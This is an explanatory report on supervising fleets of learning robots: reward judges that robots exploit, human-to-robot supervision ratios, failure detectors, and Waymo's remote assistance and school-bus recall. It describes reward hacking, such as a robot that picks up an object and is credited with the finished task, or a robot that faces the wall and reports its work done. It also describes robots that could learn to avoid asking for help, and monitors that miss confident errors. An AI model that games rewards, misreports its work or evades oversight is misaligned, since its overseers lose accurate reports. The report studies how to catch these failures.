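Schroeder and colleagues had robots learn 40 tasks from scratch with only a judge's scores as the reward. With their own judge, SOLE-R1, which reasons in writing, robots reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini 3 Pro. Most failures with GPT-5 and Gemini came from exploitation, whereas most of those with SOLE-R1 came from weak guidance. A review of 100 episodes by hand, covering all the judges, found different errors behind the failures:

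| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a success that the images contradict | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Could not tell an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Gave credit for a promising position, such as a gripper near a handle | 15% | 18% | 20% |

These shares are rough because the sample is small. Both general-purpose models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The physical part of the test covered six tasks with one training run each. People reset the scene by hand, at about 75 episodes an hour.

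Removing different parts of SOLE-R1's training data caused different failures. Without the written reasoning, its scores became flatter and more tasks failed because the robots lacked guidance. When the researchers removed the simulated failures, which they had made by inserting random actions into expert runs, robots exploited the judge more often, even though the training data still included reversed videos.

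Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, give a clear example of exploitation. A simulated robot was trained to assemble a nut, with a general-purpose vision-language model's judgments of success as its reward. Its reward rose during training, but it never completed the task. The model often judged the task complete too early, for instance as soon as the robot had picked up the object.

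Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction that the judge receives. It cuts a few labelled demonstrations into clips that end at different moments, so that most show an unfinished task. A second model proposes new wordings, and the program keeps a wording if it improves

$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR},$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects and TPR is the share of finished ones that it accepts. In a task where the robot moves a can, the best wording cut false positives from 26.1% to 0%, but true positives also fell, from 100% to 68.8%.

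That tradeoff is good for a robot early in training. Suppose the robot succeeds in 10 of 100 episodes and these rates hold for whole episodes. It would receive 10 deserved rewards and about 23 undeserved ones with the original wording, compared with about 7 deserved rewards and no undeserved ones with the new wording.

On a physical arm that learned to put a lid on a pot, success after about 100 episodes was 20% higher with the rewritten instruction than with the original, and about as high as with a hand-defined success test. The 0% figure is probably too optimistic, because Gumbsch and colleagues measured it on the demonstrations they had used to choose the wording. Those demonstrations also show unfinished work but not work on the wrong object, so a rewritten instruction might not have prevented the wrong-drawer failures.

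### Testing a judge on the starting policy

Because the reweighting rule needs only the starting policy's episodes, developers can use it to test a judge before they train on it:

1. Run the starting policy for a few hundred episodes.
2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every episode with the judge.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the episodes they could replace. These are all episodes in the drawer task, but only the correct stacks in the cube task. If the wrong-object failures score higher, training will probably make them more common.

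The test gave the right answer in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and in seven of them before training. It needed 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. In the drawer task, the average score was 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all episodes. On videos of the starting policy on the physical arm, the averages were 0.59 for wrong-drawer failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all trials. The researchers scored those videos after the trials, so the agreement with the known result wasn't a prediction.

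The main limitation is that someone has to know which failure to look for, and the starting policy has to produce it. If a cleaning robot faces the wall in one episode in 1,000, a sample of 512 episodes has a 60% chance of containing no example. Suppose the judge gives facing the wall a score of 1 and scores the other outcomes as in the worked case. Training with $\beta = 0.05$ would then raise the share of episodes in which the robot faces the wall from 0.1% to about 20%.

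Training for less time doesn't remove the problem. In runs from a second starting policy, success had risen by 1.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 0.7 points after a quarter of the training. By the end, success had risen by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. Stopping early would have prevented some wrong-drawer failures but also most of the improvement in success.

### Re-rendered rewards

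If the judge fails the test, a developer can change what it sees. Luo and colleagues did this in the simulator. After each episode, a program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the eight frames again and gives them to the same judge. If the arm opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new frames show both drawers closed, so the episode gets a low score.

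In the drawer task, training on these re-rendered frames raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, almost the same as training on the true reward. In the cube arrangement where Robometer had raised decoy stacks to 69%, training on the re-rendered reward eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained on the re-rendered reward succeeded about as often as those from ordinary Robometer training, but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials instead of 24.2%.

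Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back did not help. Training on a cruder rule, which cancelled the reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. The arm had nudged another drawer in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes.

The same idea would catch a simulated cleaning robot that pushes a rug over dirt, because the program would put the rug back and expose the dirt. This requires a simulator that can restore the scene. In a real office, a person would have to move the rug, which amounts to an inspection. The idea also doesn't correct the judge's other errors, such as mistaking a beige stain for clean carpet.

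### Human labels during training

People can also correct the judge while the robot learns. New labels matter because a trained robot encounters situations that the original test videos didn't contain.

Luo and colleagues fitted a small classifier to 384 drawer episodes labelled as successes or failures. Three quarters of the episodes came from earlier rounds of development, including some by policies already trained on a judge's scores. Training on the classifier raised success by 15.8 points with no increase in wrong-drawer failures, while training the same starting policy on Robometer's scores raised success by 8.4 points. Multiplying the two scores worked no better than using the classifier alone, so Robometer added nothing once the labels were available. The labels came from the simulator, and human labels would contain some mistakes.

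*EvoHIL* (2026) describes a success classifier that keeps learning during training. A person confirms each success, and any moment without a confirmation counts as a non-success, even if the classifier reported one. The classifier's false positives therefore can't become training examples of success. The classifier gives a reward only if its output stays above a high threshold for several consecutive frames, and a new version replaces the old one only after passing a test on held-out data. However, a late or forgotten confirmation trains the classifier to reject real successes, which could make it too weak to train the robot.

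Comparing clips may take people less effort than watching the robot constantly. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of clips of a simulated robot opening a window, with 20 pairs for every 10,000 steps and 400 in total. Their choices corrected a simple reward that the designers had supplied in advance, and the robot learned faster than with a method that started without one. The volunteers could also see each clip's total reward, so their judgements may not have been fully independent of it.

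### An evaluator that never supplies the reward

Luo and colleagues recommend tracking outcomes with measurements that are independent of the reward. These measurements should count specific failures as well as successes, because the success rate alone looked good in the drawer task.

A second automated judge may share the first one's errors. On the starting policy's drawer episodes, RoboReward-8B gave wrong-drawer failures and successes the same average score, 0.95. If it had evaluated the policies trained on Robometer, it would have treated many wrong-drawer openings as successes. Even a good evaluator can become less reliable if developers repeatedly choose whichever policy it scores highest, because this also selects for its errors. Developers should reserve some human checks that they don't use to choose policies.

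Small evaluations can miss the problem. In an earlier test on the physical arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 22.5% to 37.5% after Robometer training, but each policy had only 40 trials, so the difference could have been chance.

The table compares the human work, using the company's pace of 200 reports per reviewer per day where the task is to label videos.

| Remedy | Tested on a physical robot? | Human work |
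|---|---|---|
| Testing the judge on the starting policy | Yes, on recorded trials | 120 to 512 labels, or 0.6 to 2.6 reviewer-days |
| Re-rendered reward | Yes, after training in simulation | No labels, but someone has to build the simulator |
| Rewritten instruction | Yes, including the training | 3 to 10 labelled demonstrations |
| Classifier fitted to outcome labels | No | 384 labels, or 1.9 reviewer-days |
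| Comparisons during training | No, the volunteers judged a simulated robot | 400 comparisons, or under half an hour at the pace of the 2017 backflip experiment |
| Held-out evaluation | Yes | 120 trials per training reward, or 0.6 reviewer-days plus time to run the robot |

Labelling 512 starting episodes would take about a quarter of the company's review capacity for one day, which is little work compared with retraining 1,000 robots. This estimate holds only if a reviewer can recognise the failure on video. If the failure is dirt under a rug and each label requires a two-hour inspection, the same 512 labels would occupy all ten reviewers for about 13 working days.

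## Dividing a few supervisors among many robots

So far, the company's reviewers have judged work after the robots finished it. People can also intervene while a robot is working, for example to free it from a corner or steer it by remote control. The company has 1,000 robots and ten people on duty, so its supervision ratio is 100 robots per person. Whether one person can handle that many depends on how often the robots need help and how long each intervention takes.

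### Fan-out

Researchers in human-robot interaction call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, a paper from 2003, calculate it as

$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT},$$

where the neglect time $NT$ is how long a robot works acceptably without attention and $IT$ is how long each interaction takes. If a robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can operate ten. For a fan-out of 100, each robot would have to run for 99 minutes per minute of help. At 20 rooms in an eight-hour day, that is about four rooms.

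A year later, Olsen and Wood found in *Fan-out* that neglect times measured on the robots alone were too long, because people often intervened before a robot needed help. They saw it heading for a dead end or didn't trust it to get around an obstacle. Olsen and Wood therefore used the activity time $AT$, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command, and calculated $FO = AT/IT$. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) separated how long a robot can manage by itself from how long a person thinks it can. They found that the two most common models overestimate fan-out. The larger the gap between these two times, the further the actual fan-out falls below what the robots would allow.

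Olsen and Wood tested their formula with eight people, who each had 18 robots to search simulated mazes for ten targets. When the robots stopped at the first obstacle, people kept an average of 1.5 of them moving. When the robots could plan a way around nearby obstacles, the average was 5.1, and it rose to 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles.

Most interaction effort is thinking, which nobody can time directly. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to help, remembering what that robot was doing, working out a solution and entering the command. They estimated the total by dividing activity time by fan-out. For the planning robots, an activity time of 14.4 and a fan-out of 5.1 give an interaction effort of about 2.8. A smaller screen, which forced people to scroll, raised interaction effort by 25% to 46%.

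### Queues and unnoticed problems

The basic formula assumes that robots need help one at a time and that someone notices immediately. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add a waiting time $WT$:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1.$$

Wait time includes the time a vehicle waits while the operator helps another one, and the time before the operator realises that the vehicle needs help. If each robot in the ten-robot example waits two minutes, the fan-out drops from 10 to $9/3 + 1 = 4$.

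Cummings and Mitchell simulated one person supervising four military drones. Including waiting times lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mostly because operators failed to notice problems. Capacity still fell by 36% in a highly automated version where the operator only handled exceptions. If the same reductions applied to a ratio of 100 robots per supervisor, one supervisor could handle 33 robots with the larger reduction or 64 with the smaller, and the company would need about 30 or 16 supervisors, respectively.

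Average workload can hide these waits. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the load on one operator from trials with a single robot as

$$\rho_N = N\,\frac{T_{\text{int}}}{T_{\text{auto}}},$$

where $T_{\text{int}}$ is the total intervention time and $T_{\text{auto}}$ is the total running time. In a test-tube task, the robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds, so ten robots would keep one person busy 30.8% of the time. The other three tasks gave 8.5% to 23.6%. The estimate says nothing about how often several robots need help together. If the ten robots' problems were independent, at least two would overlap about 4% of the time.

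Problems in a building are often correlated. If a lift breaks down and strands 50 robots that each need a minute of help from the same supervisor, the last one waits 49 minutes. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which people performed much worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. A supervisor with 100 robots, the theoretical fan-out, would be busy all the time, so 70 robots is a safer maximum even before accounting for the time robots spend waiting for help.

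Some systems keep the operator busy on purpose. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a queue in which robot arms do the easy parts of a task and wait for a person to demonstrate the hard parts. To keep the person busy, the number of robots must be at least the person's working rate divided by each robot's, plus one. If the person can demonstrate 30 segments an hour and each robot gets five ready, seven robots are enough. Keeping the operator busy makes sense for collecting demonstrations, where a robot can wait without much harm, but supervisors who handle accidents need spare time.

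### Fleet-DAgger

When several robots need help, someone or something has to choose which gets it. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) study this choice in *Fleet-DAgger* for fleets that learn from interventions, a setting they call interactive fleet learning. $N$ robots share one policy, and a much smaller number $M$ of humans supervise them. An allocation rule assigns supervisors to robots at each time step, and each supervisor can help only one robot at a time.

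Fleet-DAgger is a family of such rules, each with a different priority score. Hoque and colleagues propose C.U.R., which ranks stuck robots first, then those whose policy is uncertain, then those at risk of getting stuck. It measures uncertainty by training several copies of the policy on different parts of the data and checking how much their proposed actions differ. A separately trained model estimates the risk of getting stuck.

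Suppose Ana and Ben supervise six cleaning robots, and every reset or turn of remote control lasts at least five time steps. One cycle might go as follows:

1. The program scores all six robots. Robots 1 and 2 are stuck, robot 3 is uncertain, robot 4 is at risk, and robots 5 and 6 have a priority of zero.
2. Ana is three steps into resetting robot 1, so she stays with it. Ben has just finished five steps with robot 6, which no longer needs him. If it still had a high priority, he would stay.
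3. The program ranks the robots that need help and have no supervisor, in the order 2, 3, 4.
4. Ben goes to robot 2. Robots 3 and 4 continue without help.
5. The program adds any actions that people took by remote control to a shared dataset, and trains the policy to imitate them. Resets add no training data. All six robots receive the updated policy.

At the start of training, C.U.R. leaves stuck robots idle so that people can spend their time on demonstrations. Otherwise, people would keep resetting robots that would soon get stuck again because their policy is still poor.

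Hoque and colleagues measure the result by the return on human effort, which is the expected value of

$$\frac{M}{N} \cdot \frac{\text{total reward of the fleet}}{1 + \text{total human time}}.$$

In the experiments, each successful task earns a reward of 1, and human time is measured in hundreds of time steps. If 100 robots with ten supervisors complete 600 tasks and use 20,000 steps of human time, the return is $0.1 \times 600/201$, or about 0.30.

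They simulated 100 robots for 10,000 time steps on three tasks, with ten trained programs in place of human supervisors. C.U.R.'s return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the other methods. They then ran the trained policies for another 10,000 steps with resets but no remote control. The table shows how many tasks each fleet completed.

| How the program allocated help in training | Humanoid walking | Four-legged walking | Turning a cube in a robot hand |
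|---|---|---|---|
| Resets only, policy trained on recorded demonstrations | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| At random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| By uncertainty, then to stuck robots | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |

Random allocation, which used about as much supervisor time as C.U.R., trained the best policy for the robot hand and came close to C.U.R. in humanoid walking. Helping robots that the priority score would pass over therefore does not necessarily waste training time.

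In a physical test, two people supervised four robot arms that pushed cubes to target positions. C.U.R. again did best, but only by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest that uncertainty was a poor guide because a person may choose any of several equally good pushes, which makes the policy uncertain even when the robot needs no help. Their model also assumes that supervisors always know what is happening and can switch robots instantly, which Cummings and Mitchell's results contradict.

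To calculate the return on human effort, the company would need to base the reward on checks of the floor rather than on the robots' own "task done" reports. Otherwise, a robot that faced the wall all day, reported its tasks done and never needed help would have an excellent score.

### Sirius-Fleet and larger fleets

Fleet-DAgger scores the robots' present situations. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Sirius-Fleet, a system that tries to predict trouble. A model trained on robot videos generates several possible continuations of the current scene in a compressed form. One detector compares these continuations with moments just before past human interventions, and another measures how far they are from familiar situations. If either finds a problem, the system alerts a person, who decides whether to take over.

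The system raises the alarm threshold for unfamiliar situations on tasks where people seldom intervene and lowers it on tasks where they intervene often. Over three rounds of deployment, the policy's success rate without help rose by 13% on 12 simulated tasks and by 45% on ten real ones. With human help, success was above 95% in both settings. There were five human operators, and the real tasks used one type of robot arm. The mistakes were also easy to correct by remote control, whereas a mistake such as spilling a bucket may not be.

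*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) queues robots' requests for help and sends the earliest to the next free operator, regardless of urgency. A robot can also move back to its pose from before the failure while a person restores the scene. After two rounds of retraining, the rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier method that required constant supervision.

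In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two people supervise twelve robots. One watched the fleet, called for takeovers and reset objects by hand, while the other operated the robots remotely. This reduced task switching, and the robots reached success rates of 80% to 95% on four real tasks. Six robots per person is still far below the company's 100.

Adding robots also speeds up learning, which gives companies a reason to assign more robots to each supervisor. In *SOP* (2026), the success rate after three hours of training rose from 80.5% with one robot to 92.5% with four. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used up to 96 robots. After the initial training, people gave no further demonstrations or corrections; they only labelled each run as a success or failure and reset the scene. The method takes up to three seconds of video from shortly before the end of a failed run, finds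 the most similar moments in successful runs across the fleet, and trains the policy more often on what those robots did next.

The resulting policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials on five tasks, on robots that had not collected any training data. In a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. But the people in this experiment judged every run, which the company's ten reviewers can't do. If a reviewer labelled a failed run as a success, the fleet would learn to imitate that run.

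### What triggers a request for help

When people can't judge every run, the system needs a rule for when to involve them. The simplest is to ask for help when the robot is uncertain. KnowNo, which Allen Ren and co-authors introduced in 2023, does this for robots whose plans come from a language model. Suppose a cleaning robot is told to "clear the desk". The model generates several possible actions and assigns each a probability, such as 0.55 for throwing the papers away, 0.35 for stacking them and 0.10 for leaving them. The robot discards every option below a threshold and asks a person if more than one remains.

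The threshold comes from a method called conformal prediction. The designers collect, say, 99 example situations in which they know the right action, and record the probability the model gave that action in each one. To keep the right action among the remaining options at least 90% of the time, they set the threshold at the tenth-lowest of the 99 probabilities. If that value is 0.2, two options remain for the desk, and the robot asks. The guarantee is an average over new situations of the same kind as the examples, so it may not hold in an unfamiliar building.

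Other detectors use the policy's internal features, the numbers that its neural network computes from the camera images. SAFE, by Qiao Gu and co-authors (2025), learns from recorded successes and failures which features precede a failure. Yu and colleagues' detector, FLOAT, doesn't need recorded failures. It compares the features of the whole run so far with those of human demonstrations using optimal transport, which matches up the moments of two runs so that the total difference between them is as small as possible. FLOAT raises an alarm if the distance to the closest demonstration exceeds a high percentile, such as the 95th, of the distances in successful runs.

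Sentinel, a 2024 detector by Christopher Agia and co-authors, monitors the robot's behaviour. One part checks whether the policy's planned actions agree with those it planned a moment ago, and another uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that such a combination allows earlier and more reliable intervention than any single monitor. However, the video given to the vision-language model may come from the robot's own camera, in which case a view of a wall misleads both the robot and the detector.

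Yu and colleagues compared FLOAT with two simpler detectors on a physical arm. The table shows the share of failed runs where each detector raised an alarm and the share of successful runs where it raised a false alarm.

| Detector | Mug hanging: failures caught | Mug hanging: false alarms | Marble pouring: failures caught | Marble pouring: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOAT, compares the whole run with demonstrations | 78% | 18% | 98% | 9% |
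| KNN, compares only the current moment | 71% | 68% | 87% | 57% |
| VIB-ILCtrl, measures uncertainty at the current moment | 36% | 8% | 43% | 4% |

The uncertainty detector rarely interrupted a good run, but it missed more than half of the failures. Yu and colleagues report that FLOAT's accuracy averaged almost 95% over four tasks, more than 20% higher than Sentinel's action check. Accuracy here is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that raise no false alarm. FLOAT scored 80% on mug hanging in this table, which shows how much the result depends on the task and the test.

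An alarm is most useful before the damage is done. Sirius-Fleet's predictions are meant to give people time to act. FLOAT doesn't forecast and reacts only once the run has moved away from the demonstrations, so it can be late to flag a subtle early mistake. It can also raise a false alarm just because the robot takes unusually long, as in one run where the arm struggled to grasp a mug but eventually hung it up.

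Suppose 200 of the company's 20,000 daily reports are false. A detector with FLOAT's rates for marble pouring would flag about 196 of them and 1,730 true ones, leaving time for only 74 other checks. A detector with FLOAT's rates for mug hanging would flag 156 false reports and about 3,470 true ones, far more than ten reviewers can handle.

The remaining trigger is human choice, as in HELP, where a person watches the fleet and decides when to take over. A person may notice problems that no detector was built for. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that entered an underground search competition with robots it had designed to need very little human interaction. At the first event, the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported objects of the wrong type or in the wrong place, and the team later gave the supervisor more ways to step in. But one person can't watch 100 robots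 closely, so a large fleet has to rely partly on automatic triggers.

### Confident errors

When a robot asks for help only if its own signals indicate a problem, its supervisors rely on it to report its own failures. If training has rewarded it for facing the wall, its policy is not uncertain when it does so, so it doesn't ask for help.

KnowNo's guarantee allows for some of these errors. With a 90% guarantee, the right action may be missing from the robot's options in up to 10% of decisions. If only one option remains and it is wrong, the robot acts on it without asking. This could happen up to 2,000 times in 20,000 decisions.

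A detector that compares the robot with human demonstrations should do better, since nobody demonstrates cleaning by facing a wall. But FLOAT also sets its threshold from successful runs. If the company relied on the robots' own reports of which runs had succeeded, runs spent facing the wall would count as successes and raise the threshold until such runs no longer triggered an alarm.

Learning can preserve such blind spots. After the first round, Sirius-Fleet brings in people only when it predicts a problem, and it retrains its failure detector on their latest interventions. A failure that triggers no alarm produces no intervention and no new training example. The system also treats a low intervention rate as a sign of good performance and raises its alarm threshold for unfamiliar situations. If the rate is low because people aren't seeing the failures, the system should lower the threshold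 instead.

Training by reward could make this worse. Robots in Fleet-DAgger imitate their supervisors and get no reward for avoiding them. But if each request reduced a robot's reward, the robot would have the same incentive to avoid supervision as in the monitored decision processes. A fall in requests could then mean either that the robots had improved or that they had stopped asking for help they still needed.

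### Checks that no robot requested

The company can guard against this by reserving part of its supervisors' time for robots that have neither asked for help nor triggered an alarm. Suppose requests and alarms together mark 2,000 reports a day, including 120 of the 200 false ones. The other 80 are among the 18,000 unmarked reports. The ten reviewers could check all the marked reports, or eight could check a random 1,600 of them while the other two check a random 400 of the unmarked ones.

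Now suppose a software update makes some robots confidently face the wall, which adds 1,000 false reports to the unmarked group. The table shows how many false reports the reviewers would find on average if they made no mistakes.

| | All ten on marked reports | Eight on marked reports, two on random unmarked ones |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 120 | 96 + 2 = 98 |
| Day after the update | 120 | 96 + 24 = 120 |

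On an ordinary day, the company detects about 22 fewer false reports with the reserve than without it. But if all ten reviewers work on marked reports, they find 120 false reports on both days and have no sign that anything has changed. With the reserve, the number found among unmarked reports rises from about two to about 24 on the first day.

These checks, too, need evidence from outside the robot. If each floor inspection takes two hours, the two reviewers can do only eight a day instead of 400. After the update, 6% of unmarked reports are false, so the reviewers would have about a 39% chance of finding at least one false report on the first day and a 92% chance within five days. They should also add the failures they find to the detector's training data, which would give a system like Sirius-Fleet examples it otherwise never gets.

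The right size for the reserve depends on how much the company trusts its triggers. Reserving two of ten reviewers is a reasonable start, but each unmarked report then has only a 1 in 45 chance of being checked, so the penalty needed to deter a false report rises from 9 to 44.

### Supervisors who stop noticing

All these calculations depend on operators staying alert and motivated. Cummings and Mitchell point out that operators can lose track of the situation when they have too much to do, but also when they have so little that they become bored and complacent. They can then take anywhere from seconds to minutes to notice a problem. Cummings and Mitchell also warn that operators may trust the automation too much and lose the skills they need when it fails. Some of Olsen and Wood's paid participants made so little effort that the researchers turned the later trials into races with cash prizes.

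In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps of its hand, and they missed more jumps after the first half hour. Rarity also makes failures harder to spot. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target object missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. At the company, where 1% of reports are false, a reviewer who checks 200 random reports a day would get about two false ones.

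Alarms can help reviewers find the reports that are more likely to be false. In the reserve example, 6% of marked reports are false on an ordinary day, compared with 0.4% of unmarked ones. But reviewers may also come to trust unmarked reports and only glance at them. The company could mix both kinds in one queue and hide which are marked, at least where reviewers work from recordings.

It could also plant known failures in the queue, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. If each reviewer's 200 daily reports included ten planted ones, the company would lose 5% of its checks but test its reviewers' attention 100 times a day. If the reviewers missed 30 of the 100, the company would know that its counts of false reports were probably too low. The estimate covers only failures that the company knows how to stage, so planted photographs of dirty floors would not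 measure how often reviewers miss dirt under a rug.

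## Oversight of deployed fleets that share one policy

Robotaxis are the best-documented case of a few people overseeing many robots. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs cars without a human driver in US cities, and remote agents answer questions that the cars send them. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, compared with the cleaning company's 100 robots per reviewer.

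The ratio is rough because some cars are parked or charging at any moment, so each agent covers fewer than 43 cars on the road. The fleet has also grown. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, covers 3,871 cars, which would be 55 per agent if the number of agents had stayed the same. According to the website Human Progress, China long required about one remote operator for every three cars but has since loosened the rule.

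The number of rides is a better guide to how much help the cars could be getting. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, and the cars give about 400,000 rides a week, so the agents can spend at most 106 seconds on the average ride.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, replied for the truck developer Aurora that its staff only give advice. If a truck gets no answer, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's letter describes a similar arrangement, in which a car sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, keeps control while it waits, and can reject the answer. The car's software settles most requests before an agent replies.

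Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely, as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, they can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can't drive it faster than 10 mph.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, notes that all seven declined to say how often their staff step in. Without that number, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether its ratio of 43 cars per agent means the cars seldom need help or the agents are very busy. In its letter, Motional came closest to describing a trend. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, but the company didn't say whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

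Figures for other kinds of robot are scarcer. When Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot, it did not say how many people supervise the robots. The same year, 1X began taking orders for a household robot and said that its staff could steer the robot remotely through chores it had not learned, which takes one person per robot for the length of the chore.

### Assistance and audit

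Assistance means that an agent answers a car's request for help to keep the car moving. An audit checks whether the record of a drive is true by comparing it with other evidence. The ratio of 43 cars per agent covers only assistance. Waymo's agents don't watch cars for trouble, so no agent sees a mistake that the car's software doesn't register.

The agents also depend on the car for their evidence. According to Zoox's letter, its staff receive the same images and sound as the driving software and can see its planned next action. This helps them answer questions, but a blocked camera could mislead both them and the software.

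The companies do review their agents' work, as their letters to Markey describe:

| Company | What remote staff may do | How the company reviews their work |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Records every session and reviews recordings |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a driving choice | Records screens, searches a database of interactions, observes shifts |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | Logs interactions for safety analysis |
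| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Monitors and audits interactions |
| Tesla | Give advice, nudge the car, drive it at up to 10 mph | Audits selected sessions weekly and help requests at random |
| Waymo | Give advice | Logs every interaction and checks a sample |
| Zoox | Assess a scene or suggest a path | Records all input, tests and audits staff |

These reviews can catch an agent's wrong answer, but not a car's failure to request help when it should have. In 2025 Waymo also had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit its remote assistance, including a site visit of several days. The auditors compared training and daily practice with an industry guideline, which is useful but doesn't test what the cars record.

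Waymo does look for errors for which no car requested help. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) credits "field monitoring" with finding a car that drove on too early at a school bus in September 2025, which led to no citation. But the letter to Markey doesn't give the number of people who do this work or the share of drives they examine, and those figures would be more useful for judging oversight than the number of agents.

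### One error on every car

Robots that share a policy also share its mistakes, which makes rare mistakes much easier to find. Waymo's 3,000 cars drove about four million miles a week in early 2026, or about 1,300 miles each. An error that occurs once per million miles would appear about once every 14 years in a single car, but about four times a week across the fleet.

In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), based on one media report from Atlanta. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and from this mileage and its discussions with Waymo, the agency concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before. If each car had had its own human driver, one bad manoeuvre would have been little evidence about how the others drove.

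The same property makes failures occur in groups. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. According to the July recall report, the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. On a single day in April, five cars in Phoenix had made a related mistake by driving past signs for closed ramps.

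Requests for help can also come all at once. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) mentions a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic because the lights were out. Waymo later explained that many cars had asked for confirmation at dark traffic lights at the same time, creating a backlog that delayed the answers. As a precaution, Zoox's letter says, the company puts fewer robotaxis on the road when its remote staff are too busy.

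On the other hand, a company can correct a shared error everywhere at once. On 20 April 2026, one empty Waymo car slowed for a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road but drove into it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on the same day the company restricted all 3,791 cars from fast roads at times and places where flooding was likely. The restriction didn't make the software stop for water, but it reduced the risk while engineers worked on a permanent fix.

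Pooling results across a fleet can hide problems specific to one robot, such as a clouded lens, or to one place, since a policy that works in Phoenix may fail in San Francisco. Results from different software versions shouldn't be averaged together either, because an update can introduce a new error, as happened with the school buses.

### School buses in Austin

In the US, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that shows flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo also instructs its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. According to Waymo's 2025 recall report, with this release a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's signals were still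 active.

The evidence in Austin, Texas, came from outside the cars. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the school district had installed cameras on the stop arms of all its buses in 2016. The bus drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo. After the incident in Atlanta, the district's police reviewed the footage and found Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) informed Waymo that the count had reached 19 by 20 November.

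In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often, traced the cause and wrote a fix. The company installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall for 3,067 cars in December. For software, a recall means a formal notice and an update, so the cars stayed on the road. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that the district had asked Waymo to stop driving while its buses were operating and that, according to a spokesperson, Waymo refused. Waymo's same-day restriction after the flood shows that it can limit where and when its whole fleet drives.

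The faulty release may not explain all the violations. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, the earliest from 25 September. But according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the district's 19 recordings cover a period that began on 19 August. Most cars did not have the release until about a month later.

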